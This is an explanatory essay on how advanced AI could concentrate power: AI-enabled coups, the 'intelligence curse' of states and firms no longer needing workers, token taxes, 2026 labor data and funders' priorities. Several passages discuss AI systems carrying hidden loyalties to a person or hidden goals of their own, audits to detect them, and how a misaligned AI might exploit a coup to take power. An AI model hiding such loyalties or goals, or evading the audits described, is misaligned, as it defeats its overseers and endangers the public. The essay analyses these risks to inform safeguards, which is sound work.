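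In April 2025 they forecast that an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion human-equivalent copies of an AI system by 2030. This assumes that AI will by then do the same work as a human brain with the same amount of computation, and that each copy will think at human speed. A copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so the copies would do the work of roughly 5 to 50 billion people.

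A footnote in the report gives a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion workers, because estimates of how much computation the brain performs run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Even the low figure would be a large workforce for one company. But the calculation only shows how many copies a company could run if human-equivalent AI existed, and does not show that such AI will exist by 2030.

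It is too early to check the forecast, but AI has since become better at hacking, one of the dangerous abilities described in the paper. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. That does not show that AI will match people at most work by 2030. AI's ability to do AI research may matter more for the risk of a coup, because both secret loyalty and exclusive access would become more dangerous if AI did most of the research. Fewer employees would then be in a position to notice something wrong.

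Other abilities may develop at different speeds. Davidson was surprised by a University of Zurich study in which, as he remembered it, AI-written comments on Reddit were about as persuasive as the best human commenters' posts. He expected strategic planning to take longer than coding or mathematics, because it is hard to give a system quick, reliable feedback on whether a political plan is good. A company could therefore have AI that does most of its research before it has AI that can plan a coup.

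### Whether armed forces would automate

Armed forces have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons. The authors expect them to be, but argue that competition could overcome this caution. If AI made military research much faster, a country that waited to test its systems thoroughly could fall behind. Officers might also dismiss the risk of a coup as theoretical, while the threat from a rival would look immediate.

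The United States is now trying to adopt autonomous systems faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The officials in charge of the project wrote in a November 30 memo that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

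A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. The officials plan to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, but they wrote that if Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Congress would have less influence over a command set up through such delegation, whereas Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want more than one branch of government to oversee military AI.

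The plan supports their prediction that armed forces will hurry, but it is weak evidence of coup risk, because drones that people direct are very different from robots that replace soldiers. The danger would depend on how much the machines could do without people and whose orders they would follow.

### Rules, audits and suppliers

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone install a secret loyalty in an AI system or get around a company's security. Companies could put these rules in their contracts with governments and in their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. In the armed forces, small groups of autonomous weapons could answer to different officers, or large groups could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, the paper suggests barring autonomous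 weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

The instruction to "obey the law" is hard to apply because people disagree about what the law requires. If an AI system followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person would gain a lot of hidden power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading of the law, someone might find a loophole nobody had anticipated. The paper does not choose between these options, but recommends testing AI systems on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, to find principles that rarely fail badly.

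Filan raised a different problem, that AI might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain, and an automated army could have made that impossible. In a dictatorship, obeying the law might mean obeying the dictator. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could lock in too much. He suggested that AI might predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, although someone would have to define good faith.

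Rules also do little against a loyalty that someone has hidden in a model. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want independent auditors to examine a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies could also divide development between teams so that no single team could tamper with a model, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal later changes. Davidson has since suggested that companies deposit copies of their models with a trusted outside body. An executive considering building in a secret loyalty would then have to worry about the tests investigators might have in five years, as well as today's.

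Companies also sometimes train versions of their models without safety limits for internal use, and anyone with access to one could avoid the rules altogether. A reader of Davidson's forum post about the report, *AI-enabled coups*, asked why companies need such models. The reply was that companies could plausibly do without them, except for particular tests, and delete the models afterward.

Governments could also buy military AI from several companies, so that one compromised supplier could not control the whole army. For this to work, the suppliers must not all rely on AI from the same company to design their weapons. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down, so plotters would have to compromise both.

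### Sharing dangerous capabilities

If only one person or group can use a dangerous AI capability, the risk of a coup is high. If everyone can use it, terrorists and hostile states can too, which the authors call proliferation risk. They strongly oppose giving access to a single actor. They are also cautious about giving access to nobody, because one insider might get around the restrictions and would then have the capability alone. In most cases they prefer to give access to several independent groups and have more than one of them monitor its use. Who those groups should be depends on the capability:

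| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and outside auditors |
| Political and general strategy | The public where possible, otherwise groups such as company boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

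The paper supports sharing AI strategic advice most strongly, because wide access to it probably would not cause a catastrophe, whereas one leader with much better advice than everyone else could be dangerous. Weapons development is the hardest case, since sharing that capability widely could do serious harm and keeping it secret could help a coup. One compromise is to inform overseers about the work, because they can stop misuse only if they understand what the developers are doing.

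In 2026 Anthropic took a step close to the paper's recommendation on hacking. It held back Claude Mythos and gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase for defensive work. This gave defenders time to repair their systems, but one private company decided who could protect themselves first.

### One AI project or several

Some people want the United States to combine its advanced AI development in a single project. One project would not have to race against domestic rivals, so it could spend more on safety. Foreign spies might also find it harder to steal its models.

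Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think centralizing AI development in one project would make a coup easier. If that project were far ahead, no outside organization would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties. Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. The government and armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their systems. The three researchers oppose centralization unless other risks make it necessary. If it happens, they want legislators and courts, ideally joined by allied countries, to oversee the project, and several organizations to sell access to its models.

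Davidson was more open to a single project when he spoke to Filan. He thinks a carefully designed one could be less risky than the current situation, in which company heads face few checks and a president could demand models without safeguards. He would still prefer several strictly regulated companies, and thinks even two separate developers would provide much of the benefit because each could audit the other.

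The two positions are compatible, because his more favorable view applies to a project designed to prevent coups. But the executive branch would probably play a large part in designing it, and the head of that branch is one of the people the safeguards are meant to constrain. With several companies, more people would be able to object if the design turned out badly.

### Whether the safeguards would last

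A leader who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to remove the safeguards first. The authors accept this, but think that safeguards would still help. Other powerful people would resist losing information or a veto, and a leader would find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that had few drawbacks. Many people might also take power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing the opportunity could be enough to stop them. Leaders also do not know who will be able to stage a coup in the future, which gives all of them a reason to support protections now. That reason is weakest for a leader who expects to be the one with the opportunity.

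The paper also argues that a government cannot change a company's terms of service by itself. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 showed the limits of that protection. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It also said it did not intend to use Claude in the ways Anthropic feared, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

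On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. A few days later, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man had cited any legal authority. The Pentagon then used two laws to impose the label, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in San Francisco held that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

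On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued integration of Claude into its systems a national-security risk covered by the law, Press Rundown reported.

The government stopped buying from Anthropic rather than rewriting its terms, and barred defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the customer they were supposed to restrain. Having several AI suppliers protects an army against a secret loyalty built into one company's AI, but it also lets the government more easily replace a supplier that sets conditions. Limits would be harder to avoid if all suppliers insisted on them or if Congress made them law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar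 recommend legislation as well as contracts.

The government's position also partly resembles theirs. They warn that an AI company could gain hidden control over military systems, and the Pentagon concluded that having Claude in its systems was a national security risk. But the dispute was over openly stated contract terms, and neither the company's limits nor the government's response is evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

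The courts did act as a check when one ruled against the government, but the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. If courts are this reluctant to interfere in wartime, they may be a weak safeguard in the kind of crisis the authors fear most.

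### Human takeover and AI takeover

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson wrote that even if a takeover by a person were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, the risk would deserve attention because so few people work on it. One reader thought this assumption supported the opposite conclusion. If an AI takeover would destroy 100 units of value and a human takeover 10, then a chance of AI takeover above 10% means an expected loss of more than 10 units. A human takeover that ruled out an AI takeover would then be the better outcome.

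The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent, but another participant replied that they probably are not. Someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power, and could not easily use people to supervise it because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI instead handed power back to the coup's leader, alignment was probably working well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. On this view, most successful human coups would happen in cases where nobody would otherwise have taken over. A coup in one country might also leave the international AI race running, so some risk of an AI takeover would remain.

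Davidson does not think preventing coups usually makes an AI takeover more likely. Audits, monitoring and better security reduce both risks. The two goals conflict most over centralization, since a single project might be safer from misaligned AI but easier for one person to control. He accepts that people should judge each safeguard separately and be very careful with any that reduces one risk but increases the other. He has also argued that a world ruled by one person might be worse than one ruled by AI. If so, comparing the two outcomes would give no reason to favor a coup.

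Another reader worried that leaders would exploit the fear of coups by installing allies to supervise AI companies and describing this as protection against a power grab. The paper recommends giving legislators from all major parties, courts, independent auditors and company employees access to information about the most advanced AI. That would make it harder for a leader to fill every oversight position with allies, though a leader who already controlled the legislature and the courts could still do it.

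## The argument that states and firms stop investing in people

A government could neglect its citizens without anyone seizing power, because it no longer gained much from looking after them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to replace most labor would put both governments and large companies in this position. They adapted the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Their essays first discuss office jobs and later turn to the state.

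### Automation from the junior ranks upward

When a company bought laptops for its analysts in the 2000s, it still needed the analysts. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that outperforms every junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a person. A chief executive might want to keep the junior staff, but would risk losing business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

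"The Intelligence Curse" describes how AI would replace the staff of big office-based firms from the bottom up. It calls this "pyramid replacement" because such firms have many junior employees and few senior ones. Firms first hire fewer graduates and don't replace juniors who are promoted or leave, which saves money without layoffs. Layoffs come later, perhaps when a recession gives managers a reason to cut costs, and spread upward as AI becomes able to handle longer and harder tasks. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some boards may replace them too, though the paper calls this last step its most speculative.

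Regulation, unions and skeptical investors could slow automation. Programmers may be easier to replace than senior people whose clients pay for prestige or a personal relationship, and many manual workers may be safe until robots improve. But Drago and Laine expect competition to lead firms to automate most office work eventually. They quote researcher Matthew Barnett's guess of about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

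### Why capital would matter more than talent

Investors today often struggle to turn money into results because they need gifted people to do it. Talent is rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and many of the best scientists and artists care more about their work than about pay. An investor with labor-replacing AI could run as many copies of a proven system as he could afford and set them to work on whatever he liked.

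This would also close a route by which people without money gain power, since a venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI instead of looking for founders. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would choose to even out wealth afterward, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Whoever owned capital when AI replaced labor might therefore keep their advantage permanently, and a family could owe its position to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. Even in Drago and Laine's best case, a richer and more unequal Norway, people would live well but have little chance of changing their place in society.

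The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at both deciding what to build and building it. Until then, cheap AI could instead increase investment in people. The essays acknowledge that a founder with a good idea and little money can already do more with a small team than before.

### How the comparison with oil works

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people produce income that governments can tax and companies can profit from, and because they can threaten leaders' power through elections or revolt. The comparison with oil is mainly about income.

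| In an oil state | In an automated economy |
|---|---|
| Oil | Work done by AI systems |
| Oil companies | AI companies, and firms that replace staff with AI |
| A treasury that lives on oil revenue | A treasury that lives on taxes from those companies |
| Citizens whose taxes the state hardly needs | Citizens whose taxes the state hardly needs and whose work employers don't need |

An oil state, or rentier state, gets its money from oil, so good schools add little to its revenue. Its leaders can keep the money or spend it on the security forces, and citizens who object have few taxes to withhold. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same situation, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue.

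Drago and Laine suggest watching for this change by tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that the curse it describes will be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries. They also still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, whereas AI could eventually do all of that work.

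The comparison with oil states is weaker for customers, because an oil state sells to foreigners, who can pay even if its own citizens are poor. If most people everywhere lost their wages, AI companies would need other buyers. Drago and Laine reply that governments and rich owners have expensive goals of their own, such as controlling territory or colonizing Mars, and that much of the economy could come to serve those goals. That could happen, but supermarkets and clothing companies would lose their customers in the process, so at least some powerful firms would have a reason to lobby for payments to households.

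Real oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman built a welfare state while Equatorial Guinea did not, for reasons discussed in a later section.

### The weakening of the social contract

Drago and Laine use "the social contract" to mean an arrangement in which the powerful need people and so must give them something in return. They think states became freer and better at educating people over the past few centuries partly because free, educated people made those states richer and stronger than their rivals.

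The argument draws on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues claim that states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive competition. Their example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, power spread and inequality fell.

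If AI could make a country strong without an educated population, a government that kept paying for schools and welfare could fall behind one that spent the money on data centers. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions also matter and change slowly. Their historical examples cover centuries, so they are better evidence that technology affects who holds power than that a modern democracy would break down within a few decades.

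### An illustration with taxes

The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast. They describe a country that taxes all income at 30%, before and after automation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Labor share | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax that workers pay | 18 | 9 |
| Workers' part of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |
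| Revenue left if workers refuse to pay | 12 | 81 |

Before automation, a tax strike by all workers would cost the government 60% of its revenue, and it would probably have to negotiate. After automation, the same strike would cost it only 10%, and the remaining 90% would be more than twice what it used to collect from everyone.

The government could easily replace the lost wages. Workers' after-tax income falls from 42 to 21, so a payment of 21 would make them as well off as before and leave the government with 69. But the payment would not restore workers' leverage, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues warn about with redistribution in general.

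The calculation leaves out a lot. Employers usually deduct income tax from wages, so workers would find a tax strike hard to organize. Refusing to work has historically been more useful to them, because it also stops the owners' income. People can also vote, riot or refuse to serve in the army, and some workers own shares. Governments tax spending as well as income, and they often tax wages more heavily than profits. An indebted government might fear losing even 10% of its revenue.

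As workers lose leverage, owners of capital gain it. The share of government revenue that comes from capital rises from 40% to 90%. If a handful of AI companies paid most of that revenue, the government would have good reason to listen to them.

### Whether the remedies would restore leverage

Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI that extends human work, and strengthen democracy.

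They fear that an AI-assisted pandemic or a rogue AI system would give governments a reason to bring all advanced AI under one authority, which might never give up that control. They therefore want governments to fund defenses on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid vaccines. These would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, securing old software, and researching AI alignment. The defenses could stop a government from using an emergency to take citizens' remaining leverage, though they would not give citizens any more. However, powerful AI could spread before the defenses were ready.

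Tools that make people more productive would restore their leverage most directly, since employers would still need the people who used them. *The Intelligence Curse*, published in April 2025, expects people to keep an advantage in some work for at least a few years. It accepts that this period would end, but aims to make it as long as possible. It also expects such tools to increase the rewards for exceptional talent, and a government that needed only a few exceptional people would have less reason to care about everyone else.

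For the longer term, Drago and Laine propose that each person have an AI agent trained on their knowledge and judgment. The agent would earn money for its owner, and the state would tax the owner's income instead of the agent's activities. Drago has a commercial interest in decentralized AI because he co-founded Workshop Labs. He discussed its privacy-preserving approach in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

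Personal agents would spread income and give the state many taxpayers again, but their owners would gain leverage only if the agents depended on them for something. Suppose a plumber's agent wins contracts because she knows the pipes in every old building in town. She could withhold that knowledge, and her customers would notice. If any other agent could do the job equally well, nobody would need to bargain with her.

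The democratic remedies include campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and AI that tracks lobbying and corruption. Governments could also set up a fund that owns shares in automated companies and pays citizens directly, or write a duty to meet basic needs into the constitution. The fund would restore people's income, but they would have to rely on votes and courts to protect it. On this argument, such reforms would not be stable alone, because leaders would still have little economic reason to keep them, so the argument puts great weight on keeping people useful.

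### Token taxes

In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez urge governments to tax tokens, the units of text that language models process, while governments still have an incentive to do so. At a 10% rate, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

They start from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who calculated the most that a government can raise from taxing work. As a share of GDP, the maximum is

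(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much the taxable income from work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of GDP when labor share is 60% to about 9% when it is 10%. A government in that position would have to tax something else.

The tax would apply where people use AI, so a country with no AI companies could still collect it. The cloud company that runs a model would count the tokens. If the count were unreliable, tax officials could charge a standard amount for that type of model, a method borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show auditors how its model produced the text. The first two methods do not work reliably yet, and a company that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the system.

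Drago and Laine want cheap open models and more computing power in people's own hands, but a treasury that relied on token taxes would have a reason to discourage both.

The tax would also do less about automation than it first appears to, because Irwin, Wu and Barez would exempt AI sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI might therefore owe nothing, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay the tax through a higher price.

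They answer five objections, including the risk to innovation and the threat of American retaliation, but not the worry that the tax would make governments more reliant on AI revenue. The direct effect would be small. In the illustration above, a token tax that raised another 10 would reduce workers' share of revenue from 10% to 9%. More importantly, the government would earn more whenever people used more AI, and a small country could come to rely on a few foreign companies that might threaten to leave.

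However, most of this dependence would exist even without the tax. Once 90% of income goes to capital, any government would have to fund schools and benefits from capital or from people who live on it. An early token tax could still be worthwhile if voters used their current power to decide who receives the money. Paying the revenue into a fund that citizens own would protect them better than adding it to the general budget, although a later government could take money from the fund.

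### New jobs, wider ownership and cheap AI

Drago and Laine aren't reassured by the argument that AI may create jobs as well as destroy them, as earlier technologies did. They use teachers as an example. Parents may always want a human teacher, but they would need money to pay one, and the state would have less reason to fund schools. This example supports their case only if most people have already lost their incomes. If enough work remained for people, parents could still pay teachers and governments could still tax both.

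New jobs can also be slow to appear. *Position* cites Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but wages stagnated. Hand-weavers who lost their work to power looms had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Forty years of low wages could do a lot of political damage even if good jobs eventually followed.

People could also live on income from capital instead of wages. In the illustration, if everyone owned an equal share of the country's capital, ordinary citizens would receive nearly all its income and provide nearly all its tax revenue. But governments can tax companies before shareholders receive anything, and a shareholder who sells her shares does not stop the machines. Broad ownership would therefore restore people's income more fully than their leverage, though shareholders who organized could vote on company policy.

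Wealth in the United States is far from broadly owned. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr cited survey data in which the richest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of the wealth and the poorest half hold 2%, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026).

Competition raises a different problem for the comparison with oil. Oil makes states rich because it sells for much more than it costs to extract. If many companies offered similar AI systems, prices could fall close to the cost of running them, leaving little extra profit. Barr said in a speech at Yale in November 2026 that AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also described an alternative in which a few companies won and their owners took most of the gains.

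Drago and Laine favor open models because cheap AI would weaken the AI companies and help people start businesses. But it would not make employers need their staff again, since an employer has more reason to replace a worker when the replacement costs $1,000 than when it costs $10,000. Competition could therefore prevent a few AI companies from becoming as powerful as oil states while workers still lost their leverage. The gains would then go to consumers and to the owners of land, energy and other scarce resources.

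### Labor share and jobs in 2026

Workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.9% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Reuters later put the figure at 52.8% and reported that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

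Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to a separate Commerce Department measure. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI cannot explain most of this decline in labor share, which began long before companies used language models. In the second quarter, labor share fell even though hours worked rose slightly, because businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% while their labor costs per unit of output rose at only 1.3%.

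The evidence on jobs is mixed. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Employers also announced 75,321 current or future job cuts that month, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

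Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of November's cuts, more than 16 times the October number. From January to November they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Consumer-goods makers and insurers now give this reason, as technology companies do. But total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, and hiring plans were 36% higher, according to Inland News Today (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

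Companies choose which reason to give for a layoff, so these numbers are a poor measure of the layoffs AI caused. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. He also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had similarly reported in 2025 that early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI were doing worse, while experienced workers held steady.

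That is the order Drago and Laine predicted, although a weak job market for graduates can have other causes. Hiring data by age and seniority would test their prediction better than layoff data, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

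## Three views of why donors took up the question

AI safety donors now invite people to study the political dangers of AI, and there are three plausible explanations. The donors may have turned toward political economy. They may still be trying to prevent catastrophes, but ones caused by an ambitious person instead of a rogue machine. Or they may have arrived late in a field that foundations such as Ford and MacArthur had supported for years. Parts of all three could be true.

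### A turn toward political economy

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to counter AI-driven concentration of power. It defined power broadly, to include owning a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials, controlling what people see and read, and firmly holding political authority. The institute feared that AI could give a small group all three kinds of power and leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent".

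Several of the topics the institute suggested would fit into a political economy seminar. One was "public AI", meaning systems developed and run outside ordinary companies, with more public control. A group of public libraries could run a model for their readers and answer to elected councils for how it behaved. The institute also wanted to know how to make AI companies share their gains, and suggested learning from the failure to restrain the fossil fuel industry. Other topics included legal action against abuses of power by AI companies, and new ways to find out what the public wants.

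On redistribution, the Future of Life Institute asked about ways to share income other than taxes and about "agency in a world of unvalued labour". The question about agency is harder than how to replace lost wages, because a researcher would also have to explain how people could make a government listen.

The institute warned that AI companies could become more powerful than elected governments, and it later paid journalists to track the companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. However, it did not list companies' influence over the state as a separate topic.

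In 2026, Longview Philanthropy made "Political economy for a changed world" one of the twelve priority areas in its call for applications. The area covered falling wages, mass unemployment and an "intelligence resource curse", Longview's name for the dependence on AI revenue that Drago and Laine describe. Applicants could model these threats, collect data on them, or design new taxes, markets and systems of redistribution.

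Longview was particularly worried that a sudden shock could lead countries to nationalize AI development. Suppose unemployment doubled in a year and a government took over the leading AI company to pay for benefits. People might keep their incomes, but whoever led the government would control both the best AI and the money. Longview asked for ways to provide security without that risk.

Some of the other eleven areas also concern old questions about the state. On government oversight, Longview wanted to fund work on rules requiring agencies to keep records of what their AI systems do, and on tools to help legislators, judges and inspectors keep up. On mass surveillance, it noted that governments and businesses already collect more data than they can analyze, and that AI could make it cheap to watch every opponent, "from protestors to judges". One suggestion was to require governments to disclose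 the data they buy from commercial brokers.

Another area was AI tools for citizens. Longview suggested that these tools could give every journalist, judge and legislative aide the equivalent of an expert research team. It expected companies to build too few of them without outside money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a similar move in 2024 when it created its Freedom and Fairness tracks. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. Political philosophers call this freedom from domination. The fund worries that AI will make it easier to exercise authority over others, and that people who already have advantages will use AI to keep them. The fund calls freedom and fairness a moral imperative in their own right.

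Within about two years, three of the four main AI safety donors opened their funding to questions about wealth, the state and citizens' influence. This is good evidence of what they wanted people to propose, but weaker evidence that their priorities changed, because a funder can list twelve areas and spend most of its money on two.

### Catastrophe work with a human villain

Longview's criteria were narrower than its list of areas suggests. The call was about "extreme" concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over everyone else's lives. A good proposal had to address a specific way that AI could bring this about, or a defense against it. Longview therefore discouraged work on existing inequalities and on technology policy in general. An economist who wanted to study how AI was changing pay in call centers would have had to explain how lower pay there could help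 a small group gain that kind of control.

Longview applied the same test to autonomous weapons. Lawyers and campaigners have spent years on whether such weapons can follow the laws of war, how much control a human operator should keep, and whether terrorists could get hold of them. Longview was more interested in future systems that could let very few people command an army. It suggested working out chains of command that would prevent this, along with international agreements and safeguards against misuse.

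It also wanted useful results "in months rather than years". Its first grants would typically last 6 to 18 months, and it told applicants to aim for more than a small addition to the literature or a set of meetings. It was open to longer projects and offered academics money to teach less. Even so, a political scientist who needed to read the archives of a dozen failed coups would have been at a disadvantage against someone who could draft a model law in a few months.

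These limits follow from Longview's forecast. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps toward extreme concentration could plausibly happen within five years, and that the resulting regime could last for generations. A careful book published in 2033 might be too late. Longview also noted that most of its areas already had active researchers, and said it wanted to push those researchers to take much more capable AI seriously. A donor can care about inequality and still decide that its money would add more elsewhere.

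The Future of Life Institute set a similar condition in 2024, warning that projects would probably fail if they dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need to make advanced AI safe. A sociologist who thought that AI was mostly hype, and that the hype was enriching a few companies, would have had little chance of funding. The institute was partly concerned that an AI system able to run much of the economy for its owners could also run it without them. Spreading power among people would not help much if AI then took it from all of them. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the condition on capabilities is now easier to defend.

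The institute also discouraged projects that only strengthened existing checks on concentrated power, which would include much ordinary antitrust work, unless they dealt with something new about AI. It did not accept that giving everyone access to AI was enough to make it democratic. It pointed out that the largest technology companies had become very powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Open models might therefore make some companies less dependent on others without giving ordinary people much influence.

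The best evidence for continuity comes from Forethought's researchers, who wrote when announcing their report on coups that AI-enabled coups and AI takeover have "pretty similar threat models". In a takeover an AI system hides a goal of its own, and in a coup it hides its loyalty to a person, so an auditor would look for either in much the same way.

The similarity is also politically useful. Forethought's researchers suggested that governments unwilling to slow AI development for fear of misaligned machines might do so for fear of coups, which could achieve many of the same goals. Coups were an attractive subject for donors who already paid for audits and security research, because few people studied coups and many of the researchers in those fields could.

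The Survival and Flourishing Fund's explanation of its tracks supports this account as well as the first. The fund values freedom and fairness for their own sake, but it introduces them by citing experts who consider AI an extinction-level threat. It also calls AI that serves freedom and fairness "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity".

Concern about catastrophe explains a lot of Longview's call, including the areas on secret loyalties and on AI that follows the law, where technical safety researchers have an obvious head start. It explains the Future of Life Institute's topics less well, because research on AI takeover offers little guidance on income redistribution or the fossil fuel industry. But one award under the institute's call went to the Center for AI Safety to seek research on safeguards that people cannot remove from open models. This is a technical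 safety problem, and an ordinary safety program could have funded the work.

### Foundations that were there earlier

American foundations began to fund work on AI and society in earnest around 2017. Julia Reinhardt interviewed four of them for the European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021): the Knight, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations and Open Philanthropy. Their programs in this area had budgets of $3 million to $14 million a year. MacArthur's program on technology and the public interest was its smallest, though it spent more than $5 million a year.

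Reinhardt found that most foundations had moved from paying for research to helping civil society groups use it, while Open Philanthropy focused on research into the risks of advanced AI. In the same report, three years before the Future of Life Institute's call, Fieke Jansen listed "the concentration and monopolisation of power" among the subjects already central to digital rights work. At least one AI safety donor was therefore in contact with people in this field well before it took up the question of power.

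Some of the early money went to critics of the technology companies. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until her ouster a year earlier, started the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, in December 2021. She wanted researchers to work free of big technology companies' influence. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations supported it, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) records a further grant of nearly $200,000.

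Gebru did not think foundations were a safe refuge. She wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also controlled big philanthropy, and that her colleagues could lose their jobs if a funder was offended, as quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). Her complaint could apply to AI safety donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, who made their fortunes in technology, but also to Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and to the Hewlett and Packard foundations, which began with money from a computer company.

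The Hewlett Foundation's grants are the clearest case of a donor explicitly funding "political economy". In December 2020 it committed $50 million over five years to developing a successor to neoliberalism, by which it meant the faith in free markets that had dominated economic policy for forty years. Just over a year later, it joined Omidyar Network in giving more than $40 million for new university centers (Hewlett Foundation, 2022).

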